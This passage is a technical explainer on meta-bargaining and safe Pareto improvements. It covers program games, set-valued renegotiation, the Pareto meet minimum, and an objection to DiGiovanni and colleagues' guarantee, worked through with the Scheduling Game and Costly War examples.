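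Each player names a rule and demands the gain that this rule would give it. If the two demands are incompatible, the players discard every option that gives either of them more than it demanded. They then apply their rules to the remaining options to get new demands, and repeat the process. In the main example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is better for player 1 and Nash's rule is better for player 2. If each names the rule it prefers, the demands change as follows.

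| Round | Player 1's demand (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Player 2's demand (Nash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.71 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5.16 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 5.08 | 3.33 |
| Limit | 5 | 3.33 |

Player 2 never has to concede, because the discarded options are ones that Nash's rule wouldn't have picked, and independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps that rule's choice fixed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each player's best remaining gain, and player 1's shrinks every round. Player 1 therefore ends up with 5, the same as if it had named Nash's rule. If both players had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, player 2 would have gained only 2.86 and could have done better by switching to Nash's.

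Van Damme proves that Nash's rule is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both players name it, neither can gain by naming another. The proof considers only rules that are efficient, symmetric and independent of units, and that do not hurt a player whose opponent becomes more averse to risk. Independence of units excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian rules. This exclusion matters because if player 1 named Nash's rule and player 2 could name the egalitarian one, they would demand 5 and 4. The demands would stay there, because neither rule's choice would ever be among the discarded options.

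*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a game in which any number of players can name any bargaining rule, and the game still supports the Nash solution. According to Vartiainen (2007), Border and Segal reached a similar conclusion in 1997 by asking what preferences an impartial arbitrator should have over bargaining rules.

Other procedures favour other rules, however. Chun (1988) changes van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the equilibrium property. Chun's version can produce inefficient outcomes, but *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes some of its defects and keeps the result. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, changes Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule has the property.

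Even a small change in the negotiation format can change the outcome. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a negotiation in which players make claims, may revise them and may finally issue an ultimatum. The players reach Nash's outcome if the format allows no revisions, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's if it allows all revisions.

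Players could also build on what their rules have in common. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes a procedure that improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches an efficient outcome. A simple version would first give each player the lower of the two gains that the rules assign to it. With Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, this is (5, 2.86), and both rules divide what remains in the same way, for a final result of about (5.36, 3.10). This seems a sensible compromise here, but the procedure can reward extreme rules. If player 1 names the utilitarian rule and player 2 the egalitarian one, the first step gives (4, 0) and further steps move towards (10, 0), because the egalitarian rule gives player 1 something at every step while the utilitarian rule gives player 2 nothing.

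The parliaments might trade offers instead of adopting a rule. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study players who take turns making proposals and want to settle because a later agreement is worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As these pressures become negligible, the only outcome that is an equilibrium at every stage of the talks approaches Nash's solution. This is probably the best argument for applying Nash's rule to SPIs, because neither side has to accept a theory of fairness. But both sides have to know what each SPI is worth to the other, and they can't know that if they can't forecast the default.

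None of these results stops the regress for SPIs, because they only describe what happens once both players have accepted a procedure. A player who expects to do better under Kalai–Smorodinsky has the same reason to insist on Chun's procedure as on the rule itself, and the other player has the same reason to insist on van Damme's.

A player may often lose little by conceding the choice of bargaining rule. In the main example, player 1 gets 5 by conceding to Nash's rule and 5.71 if player 2 concedes to Kalai–Smorodinsky instead. If both hold out, they gain nothing, so player 1 should insist on Kalai–Smorodinsky only if it thinks the chance that player 2 will concede is above 87.5%. For player 2, the threshold is about 86%. The four standard rules also gave similar results on average in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games. But the loss is large when one player favors the utilitarian rule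 and the other the egalitarian rule. Player 1 then gives up 6 of a possible 10 by conceding, and player 2 gives up its entire gain.

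## Announce sets of acceptable improvements

Two players who follow different bargaining rules may still find many of the same SPIs acceptable. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore propose that each player announce a set of improvements it would accept, and that the players carry out one that is in both sets. They argue that this secures each player a minimum payoff and that each has its own reasons to take part, whatever it considers fair.

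### Programs that read each other

The method is designed for program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. The program takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move in an ordinary game, called the base game. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, player 1's move is p₁(p₂) and player 2's is p₂(p₁). The players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can revise its program after seeing the other's, but each program's output can depend on the other's code. A program is therefore a conditional commitment. As Macé and colleagues note, it needn't be software, and the instructions that the parliaments give their commissions would also count.

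They illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits one of three programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program is also CliqueBot.

| Player 1's program (rows), player 2's program (columns) | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
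| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the base game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. CliqueBot adds a second equilibrium, in which both players submit CliqueBot and get 2 each.

Earlier work on program games mostly looked for Nash equilibria like this one. DiGiovanni and colleagues want to study players who fail to reach one, so they use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium. Each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the players can end up with incompatible demands even though each has chosen sensibly.

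Their main example is the earlier problem of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, which they call the Scheduling Game. The players get (3, 1) if they meet in slot 1, (1, 3) in slot 2 and (1, 1) in slot 3. They get nothing if their assistants pick different slots.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability *c* and "always slot 2" with probability 1 − *c*. The yielding program picks slot 2 unless player 1's program is "always slot 1". Player 1 then expects 3*c* from submitting "always slot 1" and can't expect more than 1 from any other program, so it should submit "always slot 1" if *c* is above 1/3. If player 2 has the mirror-image beliefs, it submits "always slot 2", and they don't meet.

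### Naming a single improvement

The players could make such clashes less harmful with renegotiation programs, which can replace an inefficient default outcome with a better one. In the simplest version, each player submits a default program and names one improvement on each inefficient outcome that the two default programs could produce. If both name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the default outcome.

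DiGiovanni and colleagues show that being open to renegotiation doesn't reduce a player's bargaining power, provided that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that when two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default program. A player can then turn any program into the default part of a renegotiation program without risk. If the programs fail to renegotiate, the player gets what it would have got anyway, and if they succeed, it gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who is indifferent between a program that can renegotiate and one that can't will submit the one that can.

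This argument works for any improvement the player names, so it doesn't help the player choose one. After a clash in the Scheduling Game, each player can name slot 1, slot 2 or slot 3 as the improvement. They meet only if they name the same slot, so they face the same problem they started with. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that both might find slot 3 fair enough, but a player who is more than one-third confident that the other will give way still does better by naming its own favourite.

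### Announcing a set

A player can cover more possibilities by naming many improvements at once. From here on, the players can also use lotteries based on a shared random draw, so the possible payoffs in the Scheduling Game fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The efficient outcomes lie on the edge between (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the two payoffs total 4.

Each player's program announces a set of outcomes, all of which must be at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If the two sets have no outcomes in common, the players get the default. Otherwise, a selection function picks one of the shared outcomes. This function can be any rule whose choice is always Pareto-optimal among the shared outcomes.

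Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will probably refuse to give it more than 1, but might accept anything. If player 1 announces only its favourite outcome, (3, 1), it gets 3 if player 2 accepts anything and nothing if player 2 refuses. It can do better by announcing every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. If player 2 accepts anything, the best outcome in the overlap is still (3, 1). If player 2 refuses to give player 1 more than 1, the overlap contains the outcomes that give each player at most 1, and the selection function picks (1, 1), so player 1 gets 1 instead of nothing.

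### Sets that depend on the other player

Enlarging a set can also backfire, as DiGiovanni and colleagues show with diagrams. As a numerical example, suppose player 1 bargains hard and accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.6. Player 1 is considering adding (1, 1) to its set.

- If player 2 accepts (1, 1) and any outcome that gives player 1 at most 0.6, the players currently settle on (0.6, 0.6). Adding (1, 1) would move them to (1, 1), which is better for both.
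- If player 2 accepts everything, the players currently settle on (1.8, 0.6), a 60% chance of meeting in slot 1. If player 1 adds (1, 1), neither outcome improves on the other, so the selection function might pick (1, 1). Player 1 would then lose 0.8.

Player 1 may therefore have good reason to leave (1, 1) out if it has to announce the same set to everyone. But player 1 can read player 2's program, so it can add (1, 1) only when that helps. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each player submits a default program and a rule that produces a set of acceptable outcomes from the default outcome and the other player's rule. The whole program works as follows.

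```
read the other player's program
if it also announces sets in this way:
    outcome = what the two default programs would do against each other
    my set = my rule applied to (their rule, outcome)
    their set = their rule applied to (my rule, outcome)
    overlap = everything in both sets
    if overlap is not empty:
        outcome = the selection function's choice from overlap
    play my part of outcome
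otherwise:
    play what my default program would play against their program
```

Each rule takes the other as input, so two badly written rules could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, as is usual in this field, that all programs finish when run against each other.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The payoff that the method is meant to secure is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM). It gives each player the least that the player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. Writing E for the set of efficient outcomes,

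PMM = (min u₁(a), min u₂(a)), with each minimum taken over all a in E.

In the Scheduling Game, player 1's worst efficient outcome is (1, 3), and player 2's is (3, 1). Each player gets 1 in their worst case, so the PMM is (1, 1). The PMM usually isn't efficient, and here both players would prefer (2, 2).

Macé and colleagues use a game called Costly War to explain why this point is special. Aliceland and Bobbesia bargain over a territory worth 100, and if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50 on average. Every peaceful division is efficient, including those that give one country nothing, so the PMM is (0, 0). Suppose the countries commit to replace war with an outcome worth 0 to each, and otherwise bargain as before. If they would have reached an agreement, nothing changes, and if they would have fought, both are better off.

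The new fallback also gives neither country a reason to bargain harder. A country that holds out and fails to reach an agreement gets 0, no more than it would get by conceding the whole territory. If the fallback were worth 40 to each, a country could safely reject every offer below 40. Among the outcomes that avoid this problem, the PMM is the best for both players.

The PMM's value depends on the game. Macé and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated, so securing the PMM would rule out annihilation. In the desert without invasions, the PMM is (0, 0), which gives each country 3 more than war. The peaceful outcomes are worth 2 in total and war is worth −6, so the countries can reach the PMM only through a lottery that still leads to war a quarter of the time. If the countries count invasions as possible outcomes,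 (5, −5) and (−5, 5) are efficient too. The PMM is then (−5, −5), which is worse than war, so guaranteeing it has no value.

### The Pareto meet projection

To secure the PMM, each player adds certain outcomes to its set. Which ones it adds depends on the outcome *a* that the players would otherwise have reached, including any renegotiation they would have done anyway. Player *i*'s Pareto meet projection of *a* contains every outcome *b* that meets two conditions, where *j* is the other player:

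- uᵢ(b) ≥ max(PMMᵢ, uᵢ(a))
- uⱼ(b) = max(PMMⱼ, uⱼ(a))

Player *i* is thus willing to raise the other player's payoff to the PMM level, but no further. For itself, it accepts any payoff at least as high as both the PMM and what it would otherwise have got. The table gives three examples from the Scheduling Game.

| Outcome otherwise | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | Player 1 gets 1 to 3, player 2 gets 1 | Player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets 1 to 3 |
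| 1.8, 0.6 | Player 1 gets 1.8 to 3, player 2 gets 1 | Player 1 gets 1.8, player 2 gets 1 to 2.2 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | Player 1 gets 1.5 to 2.5, player 2 gets 1.5 | Player 1 gets 1.5, player 2 gets 1.5 to 2.5 |

In each row, the two projections share exactly one pair of payoffs: (1, 1) in the first, (1.8, 1) in the second and (1.5, 1.5) in the third. So if both players add their projections to their sets, the sets must overlap.

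### Theorem 3

DiGiovanni and colleagues add the projection to a program and call the result the program's extension. Their Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. Under the assumptions below, the extensions of the players' programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and they give every player at least its PMM payoff. The theorem covers any number of players, but two are enough to show how it works.

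**No punishment for renegotiating** requires a program that doesn't announce sets to treat a set-announcing program just as it would treat that program's default. This has to hold for every program that a player submits in equilibrium or thinks the other player might submit.

**No punishment for adding the projection.** Each player is certain that if it adds its projection, the other player's program will announce the same set as before, possibly with some outcomes from that projection added. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other player would gain nothing by removing outcomes, because the projection contains nothing that is better for the other player and worse for the player who adds it than the old outcome. (Lukas Finnveden later found a flaw in this part of the argument, as DiGiovanni acknowledges.)

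The selection function needs to be **transitive**, meaning that if the players add outcomes to the overlap that are all at least as good for both as the current choice, the new choice must also be at least as good for both. Without this requirement, a player could regret offering an improvement. Suppose the overlap contains (1.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.8), and the selection function picks (1.8, 0.6). Player 1 then adds (1.8, 1), which player 2 accepts. A selection function that isn't transitive could now switch to (0.6, 1.8), because nothing in the overlap improves on it, and player 1 would regret its offer. A transitive one has to pick (1.8, 1). Ties aside, any rule that maximizes a fixed score that rises with both payoffs is transitive. Such scores include the sum of the players' gains over the default and, when both gains are positive, their product.

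The theorem also assumes that players have enough possible outcomes, for example through lotteries, that no projection is empty. DiGiovanni and colleagues again break ties in favour of cooperation by assuming that a player who expects the same payoff either way announces the larger set.

### The published proof

The proof first shows that every program can be treated as a set-announcing one. If a program never renegotiates, its owner can make it the default part of a set-announcing program that always announces the empty set. The new program plays as the old one did against any program that doesn't announce sets. If the other program does announce sets, the overlap is empty, so the new program plays as the old one would against the other's default. By the first assumption, the old program would play the same way against the other program itself.

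Next, the proof compares how player 1's program and its extension perform against each program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. There are three cases.

1. Player 2's set contains nothing from player 1's projection. By the second assumption, player 2's set can have changed only by gaining outcomes from that projection, and it has gained none. The overlap is the same as before, and so is the outcome.
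2. Player 2 accepts part of the projection, and the players would have reached an agreement anyway. Everything new in the overlap is at least as good for both players as that agreement. Because the selection function is transitive, the new outcome is too.
3. Player 2 accepts part of the projection, and the players wouldn't otherwise have reached an agreement. The new outcome then comes from the projection, so it is at least as good for both as the default.

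The table applies this to the hard-bargaining player 1, who at first accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.6.

| What player 2 accepts | Outcome before | Outcome after player 1 adds its projection | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that give player 1 at most 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1 |
| The same outcomes and (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Everything | 1.8, 0.6 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| Outcomes that give player 1 at most 1 and player 2 at least 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |

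Player 1 never does worse by adding its projection against any of these opponents. In the third row, simply adding (1, 1) could have lowered its payoff by 0.8. The extended program instead adds outcomes from (1.8, 1) to (3, 1), and player 1 gets its favourite of these.

Since the extension does at least as well as the original program against every program player 1 considers possible, its expected payoff is at least as high. The original was a best choice given player 1's beliefs, so the extension is too. The same reasoning applies to player 2, which makes the pair of extended programs a subjective equilibrium.

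The last step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the extended programs still left some player below its PMM payoff. The published proof assumes that each player's set contains that player's projection of this outcome. The two sets would then overlap where the projections meet, and the selection function would pick an outcome there. But that outcome gives each player at least its PMM payoff, which is a contradiction. For example, suppose both players bargain hard and would have settled on (0.6, 0.6). Player 1 adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), player 2 adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and they settle on (1, 1) instead.

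A player can make this argument without knowing anything about the other player's idea of fairness. It can also keep its other plans for renegotiation, because it can add the projection to any program, including one that already announces sets.

### Why players shouldn't offer more

Players who can both secure (1, 1) don't offer each other something better, such as (2, 2), because a more generous offer gives the other player a reason to reject outcomes it would otherwise have accepted.

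If player 1's set contains nothing that gives player 2 more than 1, player 2 loses nothing by accepting (3, 1). But if player 1 adds (2, 2), player 2 can get 2 by refusing every outcome that gives it less, and player 1 then gets 2 instead of 3. Player 1 could no longer be certain that player 2 won't respond to its offer by removing outcomes, so the theorem's second assumption would be implausible.

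Player 1 might still offer (2, 2) if it thinks player 2 is unlikely to accept (3, 1) anyway. But that decision depends on player 1's beliefs, whereas the argument for adding the projection is supposed to hold for all beliefs that satisfy the assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under some of those beliefs, the players get barely more than their PMM payoffs.

A player could also add only part of its projection. Player 1 might add only (3, 1), its favourite outcome, which the same argument shows to be harmless. DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that a player who loses nothing by adding the rest would add it, but this relies on their rule for breaking ties. If both players added only their favourites, the additions wouldn't overlap. The guarantee requires only that each player add the outcome in its projection that is worst for itself. Adding the other outcomes lets a player do better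 when the other side is more accommodating.

### Rabin's earlier guarantee

The PMM comes from work on negotiation without binding programs. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, studied two players who talk before they play a game. If they talk for long enough and their behaviour is an equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as in the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. Vasco Santos later obtained similar results for players who make announcements in turn rather than simultaneously.

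Rabin's result depends on the equilibrium assumption that players correctly anticipate each other's strategies. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Rabin also considered players who reason sensibly but may be wrong about each other, and found that they aren't guaranteed the PMM. DiGiovanni and colleagues derive the guarantee even with such mistakes, but they assume that players can bind themselves and read each other's programs, and they also need the assumptions about punishment. They define their minimum over all the efficient outcomes of the base game, including those that players could reach only through commitments, while Rabin's concerns the game's Nash equilibria.

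The difference matters for SPIs because players who could correctly predict each other would have little need for one. It also distinguishes the method from Yudkowsky's lists. Those lists can secure the PMM if both players use them, but Yudkowsky didn't show that each player would choose to.

### Who chooses the selection function

The players still have to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that this requires coordination but argue that it doesn't require bargaining, because no player has a reason to prefer one function to another. They compare choosing a function to choosing a programming language.

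They argue that players can undo the effect of any selection function by changing their sets. If the players' sets would lead to (3, 1) under one function, then under a different function both players could announce a set containing only (3, 1). Every selection function would then pick (3, 1), because it would be the only outcome in the overlap. The players can therefore reach the same outcomes under every function.

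DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine a procedure in which each player submits a version of its program for every possible selection function. One player, chosen arbitrarily, names a function, and the others then name theirs in turn. If they all name the same function, they use the corresponding programs. Otherwise, they use their default programs. If the players expect the same results from every function, nobody has a reason to reject the first proposal.

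A dispute over selection functions could be milder than a dispute over bargaining rules because the players themselves write the list that a selection function chooses from. A bargaining rule chooses from a fixed list, so a player who dislikes the rule has to accept its choice.

However, players who can reach the same outcomes under different selection functions may not expect to reach them. Macé and colleagues therefore assume that a player expects others to bargain just as aggressively under every selection function. They consider this reasonable because a player disadvantaged by a function can narrow its set to compensate. But the two players may not have equal reason to narrow their sets.

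A simplified version of the Scheduling Game shows the difficulty. Suppose the players have clashed. Each can either accept everything or cap its offer, which means accepting only outcomes that give the other player at most 1. The table compares three selection functions. One picks the outcome in the overlap that is best for player 1, another picks the one that is best for player 2, and the third picks the most equal of the efficient outcomes.

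| Player 1 | Player 2 | Function favours player 1 | Function favours player 2 | Even function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Accepts everything | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Caps its offer | Accepts everything | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Accepts everything | Caps its offer | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Caps its offer | Caps its offer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under the function that favours player 2, player 1 should cap its offer, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if player 2 accepts everything, and 1 either way if player 2 caps. Player 2's payoff doesn't depend on its own choice, so by the tie-breaking rule it announces the larger set and accepts everything. The result is (3, 1), player 1's favourite outcome. For the same reason, the function that favours player 1 leads to (1, 3). Under the even function, both players have reason to cap, and they get (1, 1).

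In this version, the players do care which function they use, and each wants the one that seems to favour the other player. If they can't agree on a function, they get the default, (0, 0). Choosing among the three functions therefore has the same payoffs as choosing among the three slots in the original Scheduling Game.

The full method gives players many more options, which might change the result. Player 2 could, for instance, announce a set that shrinks if player 1 caps its offer. The example shows only that the players' freedom to rewrite their sets doesn't by itself make them indifferent between selection functions. Both players get at least 1 in every row of the table. The theorem guarantees this for any transitive function, but only once the players have settled on one.

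## Check what the set method guarantees

Once the players have settled on a selection function, announcing sets should give each of them at least its PMM payoff, the least it would get in any efficient outcome. How much this guarantee helps them depends on the game. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the players believe, one of which has turned out to be harder to defend than it first seemed.

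### What the minimum is worth

In Costly War, the dispute over a territory worth 100, the PMM gives each country 0 instead of the −50 it would get from war. A country that demands too much therefore can't end up worse off than if it had surrendered at the start. But it may not be better off, and the entire 100 remains in dispute.

Macé and colleagues assume that the countries can agree on wasteful outcomes such as (0, 0), which they might achieve by leaving the territory empty. If they can only divide the territory or fight over it, they need a lottery with equal chances of an even split and war. The guarantee then only halves the risk of war after failed talks.

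One way to judge the PMM is by how far it moves a player from conflict towards an even outcome. The games in this table are symmetric, so each number applies to both players.

| Game | Conflict | PMM | Even outcome | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly War | −50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Costly War, if war cost each country 5 | −5 | 0 | 50 | 9% |
| Costly War, if war cost each country 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
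| Costly War, if only 10 could change hands | −50 | 45 | 50 | 95% |
| The desert, without invasions | −3 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The PMM covers 95% of the distance in two of these games, for different reasons. In one, war costs 1,000, so almost any peaceful outcome is a huge improvement, but the countries still have the whole territory to argue about. In the other, a mountain range makes 45 units of the territory useful only to Aliceland and another 45 useful only to Bobbesia. Every efficient outcome then gives each country at least 45, so the PMM is close to the frontier and only 10 units are left to dispute.

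The PMM depends on outcomes that nobody would propose. If a pass through the mountains let either country use all the land, giving it all to one country would be efficient. The PMM would then drop from 45 to 0, even if neither country had ever asked for more than 55.

The method is therefore most useful to players who mainly fear a catastrophe. It is much less useful to players who would lose little by failing to agree and mostly want a good division.

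### Why more rounds don't raise it

Players who reach the PMM could renegotiate again from there. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that repeat the procedure for a fixed number of rounds, using each round's outcome as the default for the next. If every round must make both players better off, one might expect them to get most of the way to the frontier.

Their Proposition 5 shows that the players may gain almost nothing beyond the PMM. It applies to games in which the players can't all get their best payoff at once. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, some subjective equilibrium leaves the players within that margin of the PMM, even though every round improves on the one before. This equilibrium also satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 3, which guarantees the PMM.

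This happens because each player expects the other to concede at the end. Suppose the countries in Costly War have three rounds, starting from (0, 0), and payoffs move in steps of 0.1. Aliceland expects Bobbesia to accept outcomes that give Aliceland at most 33 in the first round, 66 in the second and 99 in the third. It also sees a small chance that Bobbesia will accept anything in the last round. Aliceland must let Bobbesia gain something each round, so it offers the smallest possible raise. If Bobbesia has the same beliefs about Aliceland, both end up with far less than they expected.

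| Round | Payoffs that Aliceland expects | Payoffs that the countries get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 66, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 3 | 99, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Given its beliefs, Aliceland has no reason to be more generous. A larger offer wouldn't persuade Bobbesia to let Aliceland have more than 99. If Bobbesia turned out to accept anything, Aliceland could get 99.7 by offering 0.3, and a larger offer might leave it with less. Adding rounds doesn't help, because the countries can make smaller raises. With 300 rounds and steps of 0.001, they would still finish at (0.3, 0.3).

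The countries could require every round to add at least 1 to each payoff, which would bring two stingy countries to (50, 50) in 50 rounds. But an Aliceland that expects to get 99 without this rule would reject it.

Proposition 5 only shows that such beliefs are possible. With more moderate beliefs, the players can do much better. Suppose Aliceland thinks that Bobbesia will accept anything with probability *r*, and will otherwise refuse to go beyond the PMM for less than an even split. Aliceland gets 100*r* on average if it holds out for everything, and at least 50 if it is willing to split evenly. So if *r* is below 1/2, Aliceland should be willing to split evenly. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, they reach the frontier in a single round.

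### Finnveden's objection

Theorem 3 assumes that a player can offer its projection, the outcomes it adds to secure the PMM, without making the other player more demanding. Lukas Finnveden noticed that this assumption isn't justified just because the projection contains nothing that helps the other player at the first player's expense. The offer also makes a failed negotiation less bad for the other player, who then has less to lose by taking risks.

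Costly War illustrates the problem. Suppose Aliceland is willing to give Bobbesia 40, but Bobbesia is thinking of insisting on 80. Bobbesia believes there is a 60% chance that Aliceland would give way and a 40% chance that it would refuse. Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland offers the projection and can make its demand depend on that.

| Aliceland's policy | What follows a refusal | Bobbesia's payoff from accepting 40 | Bobbesia's average payoff from insisting on 80 |
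|---|---|---|---|
| Never offers the projection | War, −50 each | 40 | 28 |
| Always offers the projection | PMM, 0 each | 40 | 48 |

Without the offer, Bobbesia settles for 40 and Aliceland gets 60. With the offer, Bobbesia insists on 80. If Aliceland is the kind that refuses, both countries end up with 0, so Aliceland's offer to make conflict less harmful has left it 60 worse off.

Bobbesia can read Aliceland's program and see whether it would give way. But if Bobbesia insisted only against programs that give way, Aliceland would have a good reason to submit one that doesn't. Bobbesia may therefore prefer a cruder policy.

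Theorem 3 still follows from its assumptions, but the objection undermines the reason for believing one of them, because a sensible opponent may respond to the offer by removing outcomes from its set. In the published method, a player makes the offer to any program that announces sets, including one that punishes the offer.

### The proposed repair

A player could instead offer its projection only to opponents that don't punish the offer. Aliceland's program would compare how Bobbesia's program treats it with and without the projection. The check might look like this:

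```
usual set = their rule applied to (my rule without the projection, outcome)
new set = their rule applied to (my rule with the projection, outcome)
if new set = usual set, or only adds outcomes from my projection:
    offer the projection
otherwise:
    don't offer it
```

Bobbesia fails this check if it accepts 40 from countries that don't offer the projection but demands 80 from those that do. A refusal then leads to war again, so insisting on 80 gets Bobbesia only 28 on average, and it does better to accept 40. Aliceland can safely make the conditional offer.

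The check is harder to write properly than the sketch suggests. Bobbesia's program may run the same check on Aliceland's, in which case neither program can finish until the other does. Bobbesia might also react to the offer being conditional, which a comparison between two simpler rules wouldn't detect. A full proof would have to rule out these problems and then rederive the guarantee.

No such proof has appeared. The latest version of DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, still contains the unconditional offer. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni says that the algorithm should be reworked because the offer "invites exploitation". He thinks making the offer conditional will probably solve the problem, but says someone still has to confirm this formally. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists plans for its 2027 work on SPIs among the 2026 publications, but no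 corrected paper.

Macé and colleagues originally described the assumptions about beliefs as mild. They revised their post in July 2026 and now call them arguably strong.

Even a working repair would only stop Bobbesia from treating Aliceland worse because of the offer. Bobbesia could still pass the check by insisting on 80 against everyone. In the example, Bobbesia gains from this if it expects more than 60% of the countries it might face to make the offer.

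### When one side can influence the other

The agenda lists three further assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better. One is that the players commit simultaneously and independently. The proof of Theorem 3 compares two programs that Aliceland might submit while holding Bobbesia's program fixed, which makes sense only if Aliceland's choice doesn't affect what Bobbesia submits.

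If Aliceland commits first and in public, Bobbesia can draw conclusions from its choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that a first mover's willingness to renegotiate could reveal private information. Suppose Bobbesia takes the offer as a sign that Aliceland fears war, and raises its estimate that Aliceland will give way from 60% to 75%. Insisting on 80 is then worth 47.5 on average even if a refusal leads to war, so Bobbesia insists. The conditional offer doesn't protect Aliceland in this case, because Bobbesia is willing to lose the fallback.

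DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, although this needs a more careful check. Macé and colleagues describe a version for players who move in turn, but it requires stronger assumptions about beliefs.

Independence can also fail when nobody moves first. For example, two governments might take advice from copies of the same AI system. If one copy recommends insisting on 80, it has reason to expect the other to do the same. Macé and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that players either see their own choice as negligible evidence about the other's or ignore any such evidence. Copies that use this evidence might avoid a clash more easily than strangers would, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover them.

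### Opponents who refuse to take part

A conditional offer deters only opponents who want the fallback. A Bobbesia that rejects all renegotiation loses nothing by demanding more from countries that use it. Theorem 3 therefore assumes that such a player doesn't punish programs for announcing sets.

DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt this. A player may worry that it could be exploited if it responds to every detail of the other's program, so it may rely on a rough indicator instead, such as whether the other player uses SPIs at all. If it takes SPI use as a sign of softness, it will bargain harder against SPI users.

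The theorem requires players to be certain that this won't happen, but a player can reasonably take part without being certain. Suppose Aliceland never gives Bobbesia more than 40, and a fraction *h* of the opponents it might face refuse all renegotiation. These opponents demand 80 from countries that offer renegotiation but accept 40 from those that don't. Against them, making the offer lowers Aliceland's payoff by 110, from 60 with a deal to −50 with war. The other opponents would go to war with Aliceland one time in five by default, and in those cases the offer raises its payoff by 50. The offer doesn't otherwise change how these other opponents bargain.

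Aliceland gains on average if 50 × 1/5 × (1 − *h*) is greater than 110*h*, so *h* must be below 1/12. A few hostile opponents are enough to cancel the benefit in this example, because Aliceland loses more than twice as much from a lost deal as it gains from the fallback. If war were far worse than −50, the threshold would rise to at most 1/6, because the hostile opponents would also start wars that Aliceland could have avoided.

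### Knowing what the other side would have done

The conditional offer depends on Aliceland knowing what Bobbesia would have demanded without it. In a program game, Aliceland can find out by running Bobbesia's program on a different input. Governments and companies usually have no source code to run, and a treaty inspector can verify what Bobbesia demanded but not what it would have demanded without the offer.

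Suppose Bobbesia demands 80 and Aliceland can't tell why. Bobbesia may demand 80 with or without the offer, in which case the offer does no harm and prevents a war if Aliceland refuses the demand. Or Bobbesia may have raised its demand from 40 because of the offer, in which case Aliceland should have withheld it. If Aliceland makes the offer to both kinds of Bobbesia, it rewards the second kind for demanding more. If it makes the offer to neither, its refusals lead to wars that the offer could have prevented.

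The players also need to know each other's payoffs, because the PMM depends on them. Bobbesia might falsely claim that 20 units of the territory are useful only to Bobbesia. If Aliceland believed this, the PMM would seem to be (0, 20), so Bobbesia would get 20 whenever talks failed and could safely reject any smaller offer. Macé and colleagues believe the result extends to private information if the players use commitments that reveal it only under certain conditions.

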